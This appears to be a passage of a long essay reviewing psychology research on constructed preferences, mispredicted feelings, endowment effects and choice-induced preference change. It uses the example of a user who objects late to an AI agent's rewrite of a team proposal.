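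The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data. They divided each master list into four categories of related objectives and ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had produced from them. In the 2008 business school experiment, students had produced on average 2.60 objectives from their top category and 0.58 from their bottom one. If they had recalled the same proportion from every category, these figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because even random recall would produce more objectives from some categories than from others. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain after correcting for this.

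In the most informative experiment, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship, naming 6.4 on average. The researchers then gave them a second chance, with one of six prompts. One prompt was just a request to review the list and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little thought.

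| Prompt for the second attempt | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request to review the list | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then "add any" | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then "at least three" | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then "at least six" | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then "at least nine" | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81.4% |

The warning alone raised the number of additions fivefold, and students later rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28 out of 9). This is the strongest evidence in the two papers that people hold relevant values they have not called to mind, because the warning gave no hint about the missing objectives and so the researchers could not have supplied them. It also suggests that if an agent only asks whether there is anything else, a user's "no, nothing else"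 is weak evidence that the user has no other objectives.

Even so, some students may have constructed new objectives to meet the target, since those who had to find nine added more than those who had to find three. Bond and colleagues say that people may either recall objectives or construct them from more general knowledge. In both cases the student already had either the objective or a value it followed from. A student might recall wanting to live near family, or might work that out from a general attachment to family, much as a user might get from "clients buy the people" to wanting to keep the team's voice.

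Examples were less helpful than warnings. In an experiment on choosing a business school, some of the 158 students began with four sample objectives, all about reputation, ranking or teaching quality. They later recognized an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who began with a blank page. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. An agent that asks "Any preferences on length, format or deadline?" may therefore make a user less likely to think of voice.

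Category headings had mixed results. In the same business school experiment, students who had headings from the start, such as personal costs and professional benefits, wrote longer lists but later recognized just as many missing objectives as students without headings. Headings seemed more useful on a second attempt. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic first listed an average of 7.25 objectives, then added an average of 4.5 when they saw headings. The second chance itself may explain much of this gain. Among the internship students, who all had a second chance, adding categories to the warning made no statistically reliable difference.

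A master list can remind a user of voice only if it includes voice. No such list is likely to exist for a client proposal, so an agent would have to write one. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared AI-written lists of objectives for organizational and policy decisions with six lists that decision analysts had published. Most items on the AI-written lists were reasonable individually, but the lists often omitted important objectives and included inessential ones. For automated driving, for example, they left out speed and comfort. Their median score for completeness was 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 7.

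Those scores are for GPT-4o Mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so the omissions may be less common now. Keeney, whose own list for evacuating large buildings was one of the six benchmarks, called the AI's two versions "better than most individuals could create". Siebert and Simon recommend that people write their own objectives before the AI adds its proposals, according to *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins*, a summary from Siebert's university, MCI. This order makes sense given how sample objectives affected the business students.

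### Liking or disliking something never encountered

The students in these experiments knew a good deal about business schools and internships. But a user who has never seen an agent rewrite a colleague's prose has had no opportunity to form a view about it, so it seems less likely that the user's objection existed beforehand.

Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that people have inherent preferences as well as constructed ones. He accepts that context influences choices but thinks researchers have overstated how much of preference it explains. As with the music dictionaries, people rely on whatever comparison is available, and experiments on constructed preferences tend to provide one. His own example of an inherent preference was a pillow he liked at once, although he had already been satisfied with how he slept.

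Simonson extends the idea to things a person has never tried. In *Regarding Inherent Preferences*, his reply to commentators, he assumes that how much people will like licorice, chili peppers or the Nintendo Wii, a motion-controlled games console, is largely settled before they first try them. Context may mask the liking, much as panic masked Kate's memory of the date in the example from philosophy. He adds that such a preference is not an attitude stored in the mind, consciously or unconsciously. It can change while dormant because the tastes that determine it change.

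On this account, an inherent preference is a disposition to form an attitude. Anyone who objects must have had some disposition to do so, but an inherent preference has to meet a stricter test. If the user's dislike of the uniform voice was inherent, it should tend to appear across many displays and descriptions, unless something in the situation masks it. A dislike that appears only when the draft is shown alongside the result would not qualify.

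He also argues that inherent preferences have the most influence when people experience an object, because comparisons and reference points are then less prominent. (A reference point is the state against which a person feels an outcome as a gain or a loss.) If he is right, a user can discover what they like more easily by reading the finished proposal as a client would than by choosing between two descriptions of it. The late objection would then be better evidence of the user's tastes than the earlier approval. This advantage shrinks if the agent puts the draft next to the result, because the draft becomes a prominent reference point.

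James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne reject this framing in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They find the term "inherent preference" unclear and point out that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences. They suggest studying the conditions under which preferences become stable instead, which is roughly what Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments on practice do.

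They also argue that construction affects experienced utility, meaning how good or bad an experience is for the person having it. This is a serious problem for Simonson's claim about experience. A user who has just read that the agent "removed inconsistencies in style" may find the same paragraphs smoother than a user who has read that it "replaced the authors' wording". Neither user is choosing between options, but the description may still have changed how the reading felt. An objection that arises from experience may therefore still depend on context.

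Bettman and his colleagues are right that the term needs a clearer definition, but a theory of construction should still explain Simonson's observation that people don't react to new things at random. Someone who dislikes bitter drinks will probably dislike an unfamiliar bitter drink, and it would be odd to say that the occasion alone produced that reaction.

### How a broad disposition becomes a specific objection

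In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Ran Kivetz, Oded Netzer and Rom Schrift suggest that people come to a new object with dispositions toward broad attributes, or "meta-attributes", such as comfort, speed or pleasure. These dispositions may come from genes, childhood experience, needs, goals or values. When a person encounters a particular object, the dispositions turn into preferences about its features.

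A child who has never eaten chocolate has no preference for it, but may be disposed to like sweet things and so prefer chocolate to broccoli after tasting both. Similarly, the first buyers of the Wii could not have had a long-standing preference for its controller. They may have wanted lifelike games, and liked the controller because it made games lifelike.

The disposition usually determines the direction of a preference but not its details. Someone may always want a faster computer but decide how much processor speed matters only when comparing particular machines. Similarly, the MIT students knew which wine was better, but their social security numbers partly influenced the price they put on it.

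In the case of the proposal, the user may have a lasting disposition to favor work in which people can recognize their own contribution. Before the agent rewrote the draft, the user had no opinion about a uniform voice produced by software. When the user read the result, the disposition became the specific objection that the document no longer sounded like the team. If the result had been displayed differently, the user might instead have asked to put the authors' names on their sections or to restore two of the livelier paragraphs. An agent that knew of the disposition could have expected some objection, but perhaps not this one, and would have had little idea how strong it would be.

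The most plausible sense in which many late objections were already there is probably that the user held a value the result violated, and seeing the result made that value specific. But Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift admit that it is currently hard to test whether a particular choice came from a disposition or from the situation. For example, they ask whether Simonson's pillow awakened a dormant preference or whether something he never noticed in the shop made it attractive.

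### Why one objection cannot be divided into its sources

A formula makes the difficulty easier to see. In 1993, Amos Tversky and Simonson proposed a model of choice in *Context-Dependent Preferences* to explain why adding a third option can change how attractive two others are, and can even increase the share of people who choose one of the original pair. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift write it as:

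V(x,S) = v(x) + θg(x,S)

For the proposal, the symbols have these meanings:

- x is the option the user evaluates, in this case the finished document in a uniform voice.
- S is the set of options in view, such as the finished document alone or together with the draft.
- v(x) is the value that x has for the user whatever else is in view.
- g(x,S) is the value that x gains or loses by comparison with the other options in S.
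- θ (the Greek letter theta) is the weight that the user gives to this comparison.
- V(x,S) is the overall value of x to the user in that setting.

Tversky and Simonson's original model is slightly more complicated because its first component also depends on background context, such as the options a person has encountered before. In the simpler version, v(x) stands for the inherent part of the preference and θg(x,S) for the constructed part.

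Suppose a user objects whenever V is below zero. Three users, Ines, Paul and Rosa, see the finished proposal beside the draft, and the comparison counts against the proposal by 4 points, so g(x,S) = −4. If they see the proposal alone and don't remember the draft, they have nothing to compare it with, so g(x,S) = 0. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| User | v(x) | θ | V with the draft in view | V with the document alone |
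|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | −3 | 0 | −3 + 0 × (−4) = −3 | −3 |
| Paul | −1 | 0.5 | −1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −3 | −1 |
| Rosa | +1 | 1 | 1 + 1 × (−4) = −3 | +1 |

Ines, Paul and Rosa all value the document at −3 when they can see the draft, and they may object in the same words. Ines dislikes the uniform voice and ignores the comparison. Paul dislikes it slightly, and the comparison makes him dislike it more. Rosa rather likes the document and would have sent it to the client if the agent had not shown her the draft.

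An agent cannot tell from one of these objections which kind of user it is dealing with. Even if it had the exact value of V, say −3, it would have one equation with three unknowns: v(x), θ and g(x,S). For any value of v(x), some value of θg(x,S) gives the right sum. In practice the agent has even less information, because an objection shows only that V is below zero.

Seeing how the same user reacts to a different display would help, but a user who has already compared the two texts can no longer judge the document without that knowledge. Researchers who model consumer choice avoid this problem by observing many purchases and estimating how much weight a particular person gives to comparisons. They can also try to reduce that weight. Carlson and Bond (2006) limited the influence of context by showing people the levels of an attribute before asking for their preferences, and got similar results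 when people listed the levels themselves.

A long record of objections is not enough to show that a user has always held a preference if the circumstances never vary. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift point out that a preference may look stable because a person keeps constructing it in the same context. If the agent always presents its work beside the original, Rosa will object every time. After fifty proposals her record will look just like Ines's, and the agent may conclude that she has always hated a uniform voice.

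A comparison can teach a user something or merely exaggerate a difference, and the formula does not separate these effects either. If the draft shows Rosa that the rewriting removed a story the client would have enjoyed, the effect first appears in g(x,S), even though knowing this would lower her v(x).

The two parts may not add up as the formula assumes. In earlier models by Kivetz, Netzer and V. Srinivasan, context transforms the underlying values instead of adding to them. Suppose that Paul's mild dislike is worth −1 and that seeing the draft triples it to −3. The extra two points required both the dislike and the draft. One could attribute those two points to the draft, or all three to the dislike, and no further fact about Paul would show which division was correct.

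## Why people mispredict how an outcome will feel

A user who thinks about the uniform voice beforehand and sincerely tells the agent how they expect to feel can still be wrong in two ways. They may expect to like the finished proposal and then object to it, or they may expect to hate it and tell the agent to leave the text alone, when they would have stopped caring by the next morning. Only the first mistake produces a late objection, and the second usually goes unnoticed because nobody writes the version that would have revealed it.

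Psychologists have studied the second mistake much more than the first. Most of their work concerns the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. The clearest cases are of people dreading things that turned out to be bearable. Evidence of the first mistake comes mainly from experiments on ownership and from cases in which people underestimated a reaction. Research on projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more than they will, is relevant to both mistakes.

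### How people make a forecast

According to *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998), the easiest way to predict a future preference is to start from what one wants now and adjust for expected changes in circumstances. A user might picture the uniform proposal, notice how the picture makes them feel, and adjust for whatever will be different when the document arrives.

*Predicting Future Feelings* accepts that the great majority of people's predictions about their feelings are reasonably accurate, since people know they will feel bad if they fail an exam or lose their job. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review written for people who compare charitable causes, adds that people rarely mistake a good event for a bad one, but they misjudge how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. These errors matter when a user has mixed feelings about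 a result, such as a proposal that has become smoother but less personal. A user who slightly misjudges the strength of either reaction can be wrong about whether they will like the proposal overall.

People sometimes mispredict how an outcome will feel because they imagine a different outcome from the one they get. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which people underestimated their reactions because the experience contained something they had not pictured, such as the smell of baking cookies. People tend to predict their feelings from an event's basic characteristics, but they experience all its details. A user could therefore sincerely approve "a consistent voice", picturing a crisper draft, and then object to a particular paragraph because it has lost a colleague's story about the client's first factory.

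People also think too much about one feature of an outcome, which psychologists call focalism. In a study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman that the Happier Lives Institute reviews, people in California and the Midwest reported nearly the same satisfaction with life, about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5. Both groups nevertheless predicted that Californians would score about 0.6 higher, apparently because they were thinking about the weather. In another study, students awaiting a random dormitory assignment expected the buildings to affect their happiness more than the social life would, even though they said social life was more important when asked directly. The buildings varied much more between dormitories than the social life did. Similarly, a user choosing between a formal and a friendly version of the proposal may think only about formality and overlook that neither version sounds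 like the team.

People overlook how fast they adjust. The Happier Lives Institute reports that kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, but a year after the operation they put the improvement at 15. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, argue that people recover from events partly by making sense of them, and do not foresee how quickly they will do so. For bad events, this failure is called immune neglect, after a supposed "psychological immune system".

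People do not always adjust to an outcome. They seem to become more irritated by noise over time, although they expect to get used to it. Patients with a reversible ostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel, were less satisfied with their lives than patients with a permanent one, perhaps because people adapt better to what they cannot change. A user who knows that the agent could restore the old text with one command may therefore stay annoyed longer than a user whose proposal has already gone to the client.

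### Professors, tenure and a Texas election

In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and three colleagues published a set of studies that became the standard evidence for the impact bias. One study concerned tenure, the permanent appointment that American universities grant or refuse after a trial period. The researchers wrote to assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin and to people whose tenure cases the university had decided in the previous ten years. The 33 assistant professors who replied predicted how happy they would be at various times after receiving tenure or being denied it. The 47 respondents who had received tenure and the 20 who had been denied it reported how happy they actually were.

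| Average happiness, from 1 to 7 | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Received tenure, years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Refused tenure, years 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Received tenure, years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Refused tenure, years 6 to 10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. Among people who had lived through it, the difference was about 0.5, which could have been chance. The forecasts for later years were accurate, so the professors knew they would recover but thought it would take longer than it did.

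The figure of 4.71 comes from only seven people. The study also compared one group's forecasts with another group's experience, and those who would have suffered most from a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one. The researchers therefore followed a single group through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. They questioned 57 voters at a polling station and reached 25 of them in a follow-up call. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had rated their happiness at 5.00 and expected it to fall to 4.07 if she lost, but a month later it was 5.33. Their opinion of the winner, George W. Bush, had also improved, which they had not expected, even though he had not yet taken office.

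A user who is stuck with the uniform proposal might warm to it in the same way. But the studies are much less informative about a user who expects to be pleased and then objects. Across the tenure study, the election study and a third study on romantic breakups, the average size of the bias, measured as a correlation, was around 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones.

### Did the researchers' question create the error?

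Forecasters in these studies imagined an event and then answered a question such as "In general, how happy will you feel?" Later the researchers asked people how happy they were in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that forecasters took the first question to be about how they would feel when thinking of the event. If so, the researchers were comparing predicted feelings about the event with reports of general happiness.

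Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, 394 students who favored Barack Obama or John McCain predicted how they would feel if Obama won. Half predicted how they would feel in general, and half how they would feel about his becoming president. The wording made almost no difference. McCain's supporters predicted a happiness of about 3 out of 9 in both cases.

How accurate the predictions seemed depended heavily on the wording of the later question. When students reported their happiness in general, both candidates' supporters had overestimated the election's effect, McCain's by 1.44 standard deviations. When students reported how they felt about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 with the specific question and 0.30 with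 the general one. The lower correlation is typical of the field; an earlier analysis of 16 studies found an average of 0.28.

Levine and her co-authors then asked 200 students about the next election. At least 75% of those who received the general question said they had understood it to be about the election. In a further experiment, students predicted their feelings about an exam grade, and most got a lower grade than they had expected. Students who had answered the usual general question predicted a happiness of 4.42 for this outcome and later reported 6.36, an error of almost 2 points. The error was about 0.6 points among students who first answered a question about their feelings toward the grade itself, which made it clear that the general question was about something else.

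These results are encouraging for an agent that asks, "How would you feel reading this in a single voice?", but less so for individual users. When students predicted their feelings specifically about the grade, the group's average was almost exactly right, but the correlation between individual predictions and reports was only 0.31. Accuracy on average is of limited use to an agent, which works for one person at a time. Levine and colleagues suggest that the correlation was low partly because "a lower grade than expected" covered everything from a near miss to a failed exam. A request for "a consistent voice" covers a similar range of documents.

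The paper also pooled 84 earlier studies and found that people overestimated their feelings most when researchers asked about happiness in general after a delay. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert argued that this analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, misclassified studies, merged conditions designed to produce opposite effects, and miscoded some results. They also thought that focalism might explain the results of the new experiments, because people who expect an event to affect them strongly may be more likely to read any question as being about that event.

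*Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, a reply by Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), tested that suggestion. Students who considered the election more important were not reliably more likely to misread the question, and neither were students who predicted more extreme feelings about a bad grade. The two sides also disagreed about how to code the pooled studies. For specific questions answered straight after an event, the original analysis found an average error of −0.01 standard deviations, while Wilson and Gilbert's recoding found 0.50. Each figure rests on seven studies, so coders who disagree about four of them can produce very different averages. Under both codings, the error was larger for general questions answered after a delay.

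The reply also reports a new experiment on what counts as a delay. Forecasters read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their average prediction was 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Other people read the article and rated how bad they felt. Their average was 4.33 if they gave the rating immediately, 3.41 if they first answered questions about how well written the article was, and 2.93 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video. The immediate rating was not reliably different from the forecast, but the forecast was far too high for people who had watched the video.

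Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their lives overall. They still disagree about how well people predict the strength of their feelings while the event is in mind, where the error is probably between zero and half a standard deviation. In later field studies, Lench, Levine and others followed 643 students through an exam and 706 Americans through the 2016 presidential election. People predicted the intensity of their feelings about the event better than they predicted how often they would have those feelings or how the event would affect their mood, which supports this division. The error about mood grew over time. Lench and Levine also wrote the 2012 paper with two colleagues, so a replication by an independent team would be welcome.

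### Tastes that change

Even if the user correctly imagines the document, their taste may have changed by the time they need it. *Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992) distinguishes experienced utility from decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a choice, and from predicted utility, which is the person's forecast of how good or bad the experience will be. People tend to confuse both with experienced utility. A user reveals decision utility by approving a plan and reports experienced utility when they later object to the result.

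Kahneman and Snell had people predict how much they would like things such as ice cream after repeated exposure, then checked the predictions. Individuals' tastes changed, but the changes they had predicted bore little relation to the ones they reported. So a user who will see the same voice in every proposal may not know whether they will get used to it or get sick of it. Kahneman and Snell had noted earlier that people predict fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate.

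*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) argues that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how much they will change. Its best illustration comes from Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. The table shows the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over fruit.

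| State when choosing | Expected to be hungry next week | Expected to be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Hungry workers knew they would want fewer Mars bars after lunch. They chose them 42% of the time for after lunch, compared with 78% for a time when they expected to be hungry. But workers who were already full, and so had a better idea of what a full person wants, chose them for after lunch only 26% of the time.

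Loewenstein and his co-authors express this as a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Alpha (α) measures the strength of the bias, from 0, where the forecast is correct, to 1, where the person assumes their tastes will not change at all. A "state" is anything that alters how much a person likes something, such as hunger, mood or habit. As a rough illustration, if we treat the percentages in the table as utilities, α is about 0.3 for the hungry workers and 0.4 for the full ones.

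Suppose that today, with a deadline approaching, the user would rate the uniform proposal at +6 because it is finished and looks professional. The night before the client meeting, when they have to imagine presenting it as their own work, they would rate the same document at −2. With α = 0.5, today's forecast is:

0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 6 = +2

The user approves the proposal and then objects the night before the meeting. They expected to like it less by then, since they rated it +6 at approval and forecast +2, but they did not expect to dislike it. With these ratings, the forecast is above zero whenever α is greater than 0.25, so even a modest bias is enough to cause this mistake.

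The same formula can also describe a needless refusal. A user who is upset today might rate the document at −2 now but at +6 next week. If α is 0.8, they forecast next week's rating as −0.4 and reject a document they would have come to like.

Loewenstein and colleagues point out that a person who can buy only once is as likely to buy too little as too much. But someone who has many chances to buy and can't easily return the purchase will tend to buy too much, because wanting the item strongly on one day is enough to make them buy it. An agent would put its user in this position if it asked for approval every morning until it got a "yes" and then sent the proposal to the client.

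In this model, the rating of −2 is already a fact about the user when they approve the document. They would dislike the document in that state but have failed to predict this. The model can therefore represent the late objection only as a mispredicted preference, not as a constructed one. If the −2 depended on whether the agent displayed the old draft that night, one could keep the formula by counting the display as part of the "state". But the formula would then no longer distinguish a bad forecast from a preference that the display had helped to create.

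The closest experimental parallel to a late objection is a study of the endowment effect, people's tendency to want more money to give up an object than they would have paid to get it. *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes* (Loewenstein and Adler, 1995) tested whether people anticipate this effect. Students at Carnegie Mellon University saw a mug, and 14 of them imagined owning it and predicted the lowest price at which they would sell it, which averaged $3.73. A few minutes later, once they had the mug, the same students wanted an average of $5.40.

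These students had no reason to predict carefully, so a second experiment held executives to their answers. Those with a 50% chance of winning a mug named a selling price that would apply if they won. They asked for $4.16 on average, close to the $4.05 at which executives choosing between a mug and cash valued it, and well below the $5.96 that executives who already had a mug wanted.

The user's position is slightly different, because the team has had its own voice for years. An unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Loewenstein, described in the mug paper, is more useful here. People who received an object did not rank it higher among other objects, but became reluctant to trade it away. Loewenstein and Adler infer that people may notice an attachment only when they are about to lose the thing. A user could therefore sincerely rank voice low among their requirements and still object strongly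 once the agent has removed it. Users may not learn to expect this from experience, because people who forget their earlier valuation don't notice that it was wrong.

### Experiences that no one can value in advance

All of this research assumes that a good enough forecaster could correctly predict how an outcome will feel, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences nobody can. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she considers people who decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like for them.

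To choose rationally in this way, a person must assign at least a rough value to each outcome. The value of becoming a parent depends mostly on what the experience is like, and Paul argues that a person can learn this only by having it. She compares the future parent to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows every physical fact about color but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know what seeing red is like. In Paul's version, she also can't know whether red will delight or frighten her, because nothing in her past is similar enough to help her predict her reaction. She therefore can't judge how good seeing it will be.

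Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could only learn by having it, and personally transformative if it also changes what it is like to be them, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Having a first child is usually both. She concludes that choosing whether to have a child by imagining parenthood is not rational, whether the person decides to have one or not.

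*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply in the same journal, argues instead that new experiences resemble familiar ones in some respects, so people partly know what they will be like. This partial knowledge is often enough to judge how likely they are to find the experience desirable. For example, a person who has cared for a younger sibling knows some of what parenthood is like.

The reply seems right for proposals, whether or not it works for children. Nearly every user has read a document that a committee or a corporate editor smoothed over, and can use that experience to predict how they will feel about a rewritten proposal. Paul's own cases also involve far bigger choices, such as whether to become a vampire (Paul, 2019), which is irreversible and defines the rest of a person's life. Reading a rewritten proposal may surprise the user, but it will not replace their core preferences.

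A weaker version of her point applies to some delegated work. Someone who lets an agent answer all their personal messages for a year has probably never conducted friendships that way before, and may have little idea how it would feel to learn about a friend's illness from a summary. If they object after several months, it would be unfair to say that they should have known. They may also have changed in the meantime, in which case the objection comes from preferences they didn't have when they gave the instruction. For most tasks, though, users have relevant experience and mispredict because they use it badly.

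### How much a strong reaction proves

A user who dreads the document's uniform voice is imagining themselves reading it. They will spend most of the following month on other things, so they may correctly predict how reading it will feel but overestimate how much it will matter to them. Wilson and Gilbert stress that people make this error even when they know what the event will involve and are calm when they predict it, so more information about the document would not be enough to correct the fear.

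The first reaction to the finished proposal has a similar defect, because the user has just read the text and is thinking about little else, like the people who rated their feelings immediately after the article about the child. A few minutes of other work might weaken the reaction considerably, as it weakened the preferences that Simon and colleagues produced with job offers. An agent that treats the first angry message as a permanent rule about style may be mistaking a temporary mood for a lasting preference.

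An objection can be serious even if the user rarely feels it. Levine and colleagues give the example of parents who lost a child years ago. Their general happiness has returned to its earlier level, but they still feel intense distress whenever they think of the death, and nobody would conclude that it no longer matters to them. On a much smaller scale, a user may forget the proposal for weeks and wince every time they have to open it. If they still wince after a month, when the novelty has gone and the deadline has passed, that is better evidence of a lasting objection than the fear they expressed beforehand or the complaint they sent on the first day.

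## How the finished result changes judgment and memory

Working with a finished result for weeks can change how people judge it and what they remember expecting from it. A user who still dislikes the proposal after a month may tell the agent, "I never wanted a single voice," but their memory of what they wanted may have changed since they first saw the document. Some of these changes strengthen an objection, while others help people accept the result.

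### Why a removed paragraph feels like a loss

People usually give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and their reference point determines which changes count as losses. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) measured the effect of ownership in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. Loewenstein and Adler's mug experiments showed that people don't foresee how owning something will affect them.

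One of their experiments divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and marked whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices up to $9.25. Buyers marked whether they would buy a mug at each price. Choosers had no mug and marked whether they would rather receive a mug or each amount of money. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers.

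Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both would go home with either a mug or some cash. But the sellers already had the mug, so taking the cash meant losing it, and that was enough to more than double the value they put on it.

Jack Knetsch found the same effect without using money. He gave one class mugs and later offered to exchange them for chocolate bars, and 89% of the students kept their mugs. In a class that started with chocolate, 10% ended up with a mug. When a third class chose between the two, 56% took the mug.

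Suppose the team's version of the proposal has a colleague's story about the client's first factory, which the user values at 3 points, and the agent's version has a consistent style, which the user values at 5. If losses count double, a user who starts from the team's version would gain 5 points and lose 6 by switching, and so prefers to keep it. A user who starts from the agent's version also prefers to keep it, because switching would gain 3 points and lose 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how the preferred version can depend on the reference point.

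| Reference point | What the user considers | Value of the change | Version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | Choosing between the two | 5 for style against 3 for the story | The agent's |
| The team's version | Accepting the agent's version | 5 − 2 × 3 = −1 | The team's |
| The agent's version | Going back to the team's version | 3 − 2 × 5 = −7 | The agent's |

This user objects only while the team's version is the reference point. If they start to see the agent's version as their own, they will want to keep it, because going back would mean losing the consistent style. Neither reaction is more authentic, and the user may not notice the change.

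With mugs, the reference point shifted within minutes. Kahneman and his co-authors had the impression from informal trials that handing over the object shifted it more reliably than promising the object for later. Nobody has established how fast it shifts for a document a team has worked on for weeks. How the result is displayed probably matters too, since a copy with every deletion marked in red keeps the draft as the reference point.

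Users will probably mind some deletions less than others. Kahneman and colleagues found no endowment effect for tokens that people could exchange for a fixed sum, and they do not expect owners to be reluctant to sell something they can easily replace for less. A user may therefore hardly care about losing a standard paragraph on payment terms, but would care more if the draft held the only written copy.

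The main criticism of these experiments is that participants may have misunderstood how to state a price. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap*, gave participants extensive training in the pricing procedure and added other safeguards from earlier studies. Sellers then no longer asked for significantly more than buyers offered. In a reply to critics, Plott and Zeiler (2011) concluded that experimenters can make the gap appear or disappear by changing their procedures.

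Others have had mixed results with the same method. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, still found a gap for mugs. A reassessment with the same main title found no gap for mugs but a persistent gap for lotteries. Misunderstood prices cannot explain Knetsch's results, because his students named no prices. However, some may have felt it was rude to return a gift.

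Endowment effect findings from experiments with mugs may not apply to paragraphs of text. The closest evidence is from Transparent Replications, a project that repeats published psychology studies, which confirmed the effect for information with no practical use. A similar effect is reasonable to expect when an agent deletes a paragraph, but any estimate of its size would be a guess.

### How choosing something can make people like it more

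Choosing a version may also make a user like it more. Jack Brehm tested this idea in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). In the study, 225 students rated eight products, such as a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Most of them then chose one of two products as payment, and the experimenter boxed it and put it with their belongings. Later they rated all eight again.

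Some students had to choose between two products they had rated almost equally. Among those who received no further information about the products, the rating of the rejected product fell by 0.66 points and the rating of the chosen one rose by 0.26, after correcting for drift in the ratings of products that were not part of the choice. The gap between the two products therefore grew by 0.92 points. It grew by 0.62 when the products had started further apart, though the difference between these two increases could have been chance. Another 30 students received a product as a gift, without choosing, and its corrected rating did not change.

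Brehm explained the result with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. The good features of the rejected product and the bad features of the chosen one conflict with the choice. This conflict is uncomfortable, so people reduce it by changing their opinion of the products. On this account, a user who picks the uniform version over a livelier one might later play down the lost story.

### The selection artifact

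For about fifty years, psychologists treated this kind of result as evidence that choosing changes preferences. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the same result would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed.

Their argument starts from the fact that ratings are imprecise. Suppose 100 people each rate a toaster and a radio at 5. For 50 of them, accurate ratings would be 6 for the toaster and 4 for the radio, and for the other 50 the reverse. Everyone chooses the product they prefer and then rates both again, this time accurately.

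| Group | Chosen product | Rejected product |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who prefer the toaster | Toaster: 5, then 6 | Radio: 5, then 4 |
| 50 who prefer the radio | Radio: 5, then 6 | Toaster: 5, then 4 |

A researcher who compares chosen with rejected products will find that the gap between their ratings has grown from 0 to 2 points. People's preferences stayed the same throughout, although the wider gap makes it look as though choosing made them like one product more and the other less. The toaster's average rating across all 100 people would have been 5 both times. The gap appears to grow because the researcher groups the ratings by what each person chose, and those choices reveal preferences that the first ratings missed.

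Brehm's analysis also left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. He checked and found that their ratings had also shifted in favor of the chosen product, which he took as reassurance. Under Chen and Risen's argument, one would also expect this shift if the first ratings had been wrong.

The same mistake can affect experiments that measure choices instead of ratings. Chen and Risen imagine someone who gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating and then chooses the apple over the banana. If any order of preference was equally likely at the start, three orders still fit this choice: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. The cherry ranks above the banana in two of them, so this person should choose the banana over the cherry only a third of the time, even if their preferences haven't changed. In an earlier experiment, four-year-olds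 chose a previously rejected item 37% of the time. The researchers compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting the item had made the children like it less.

To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen asked 80 people to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and the gap between the chosen and the rejected print grew by 2.20 places from the first ranking to the second. The other half chose after the second ranking, so choosing could not have caused the 1.75-place growth in their gap. The difference between the groups was small enough to be chance.

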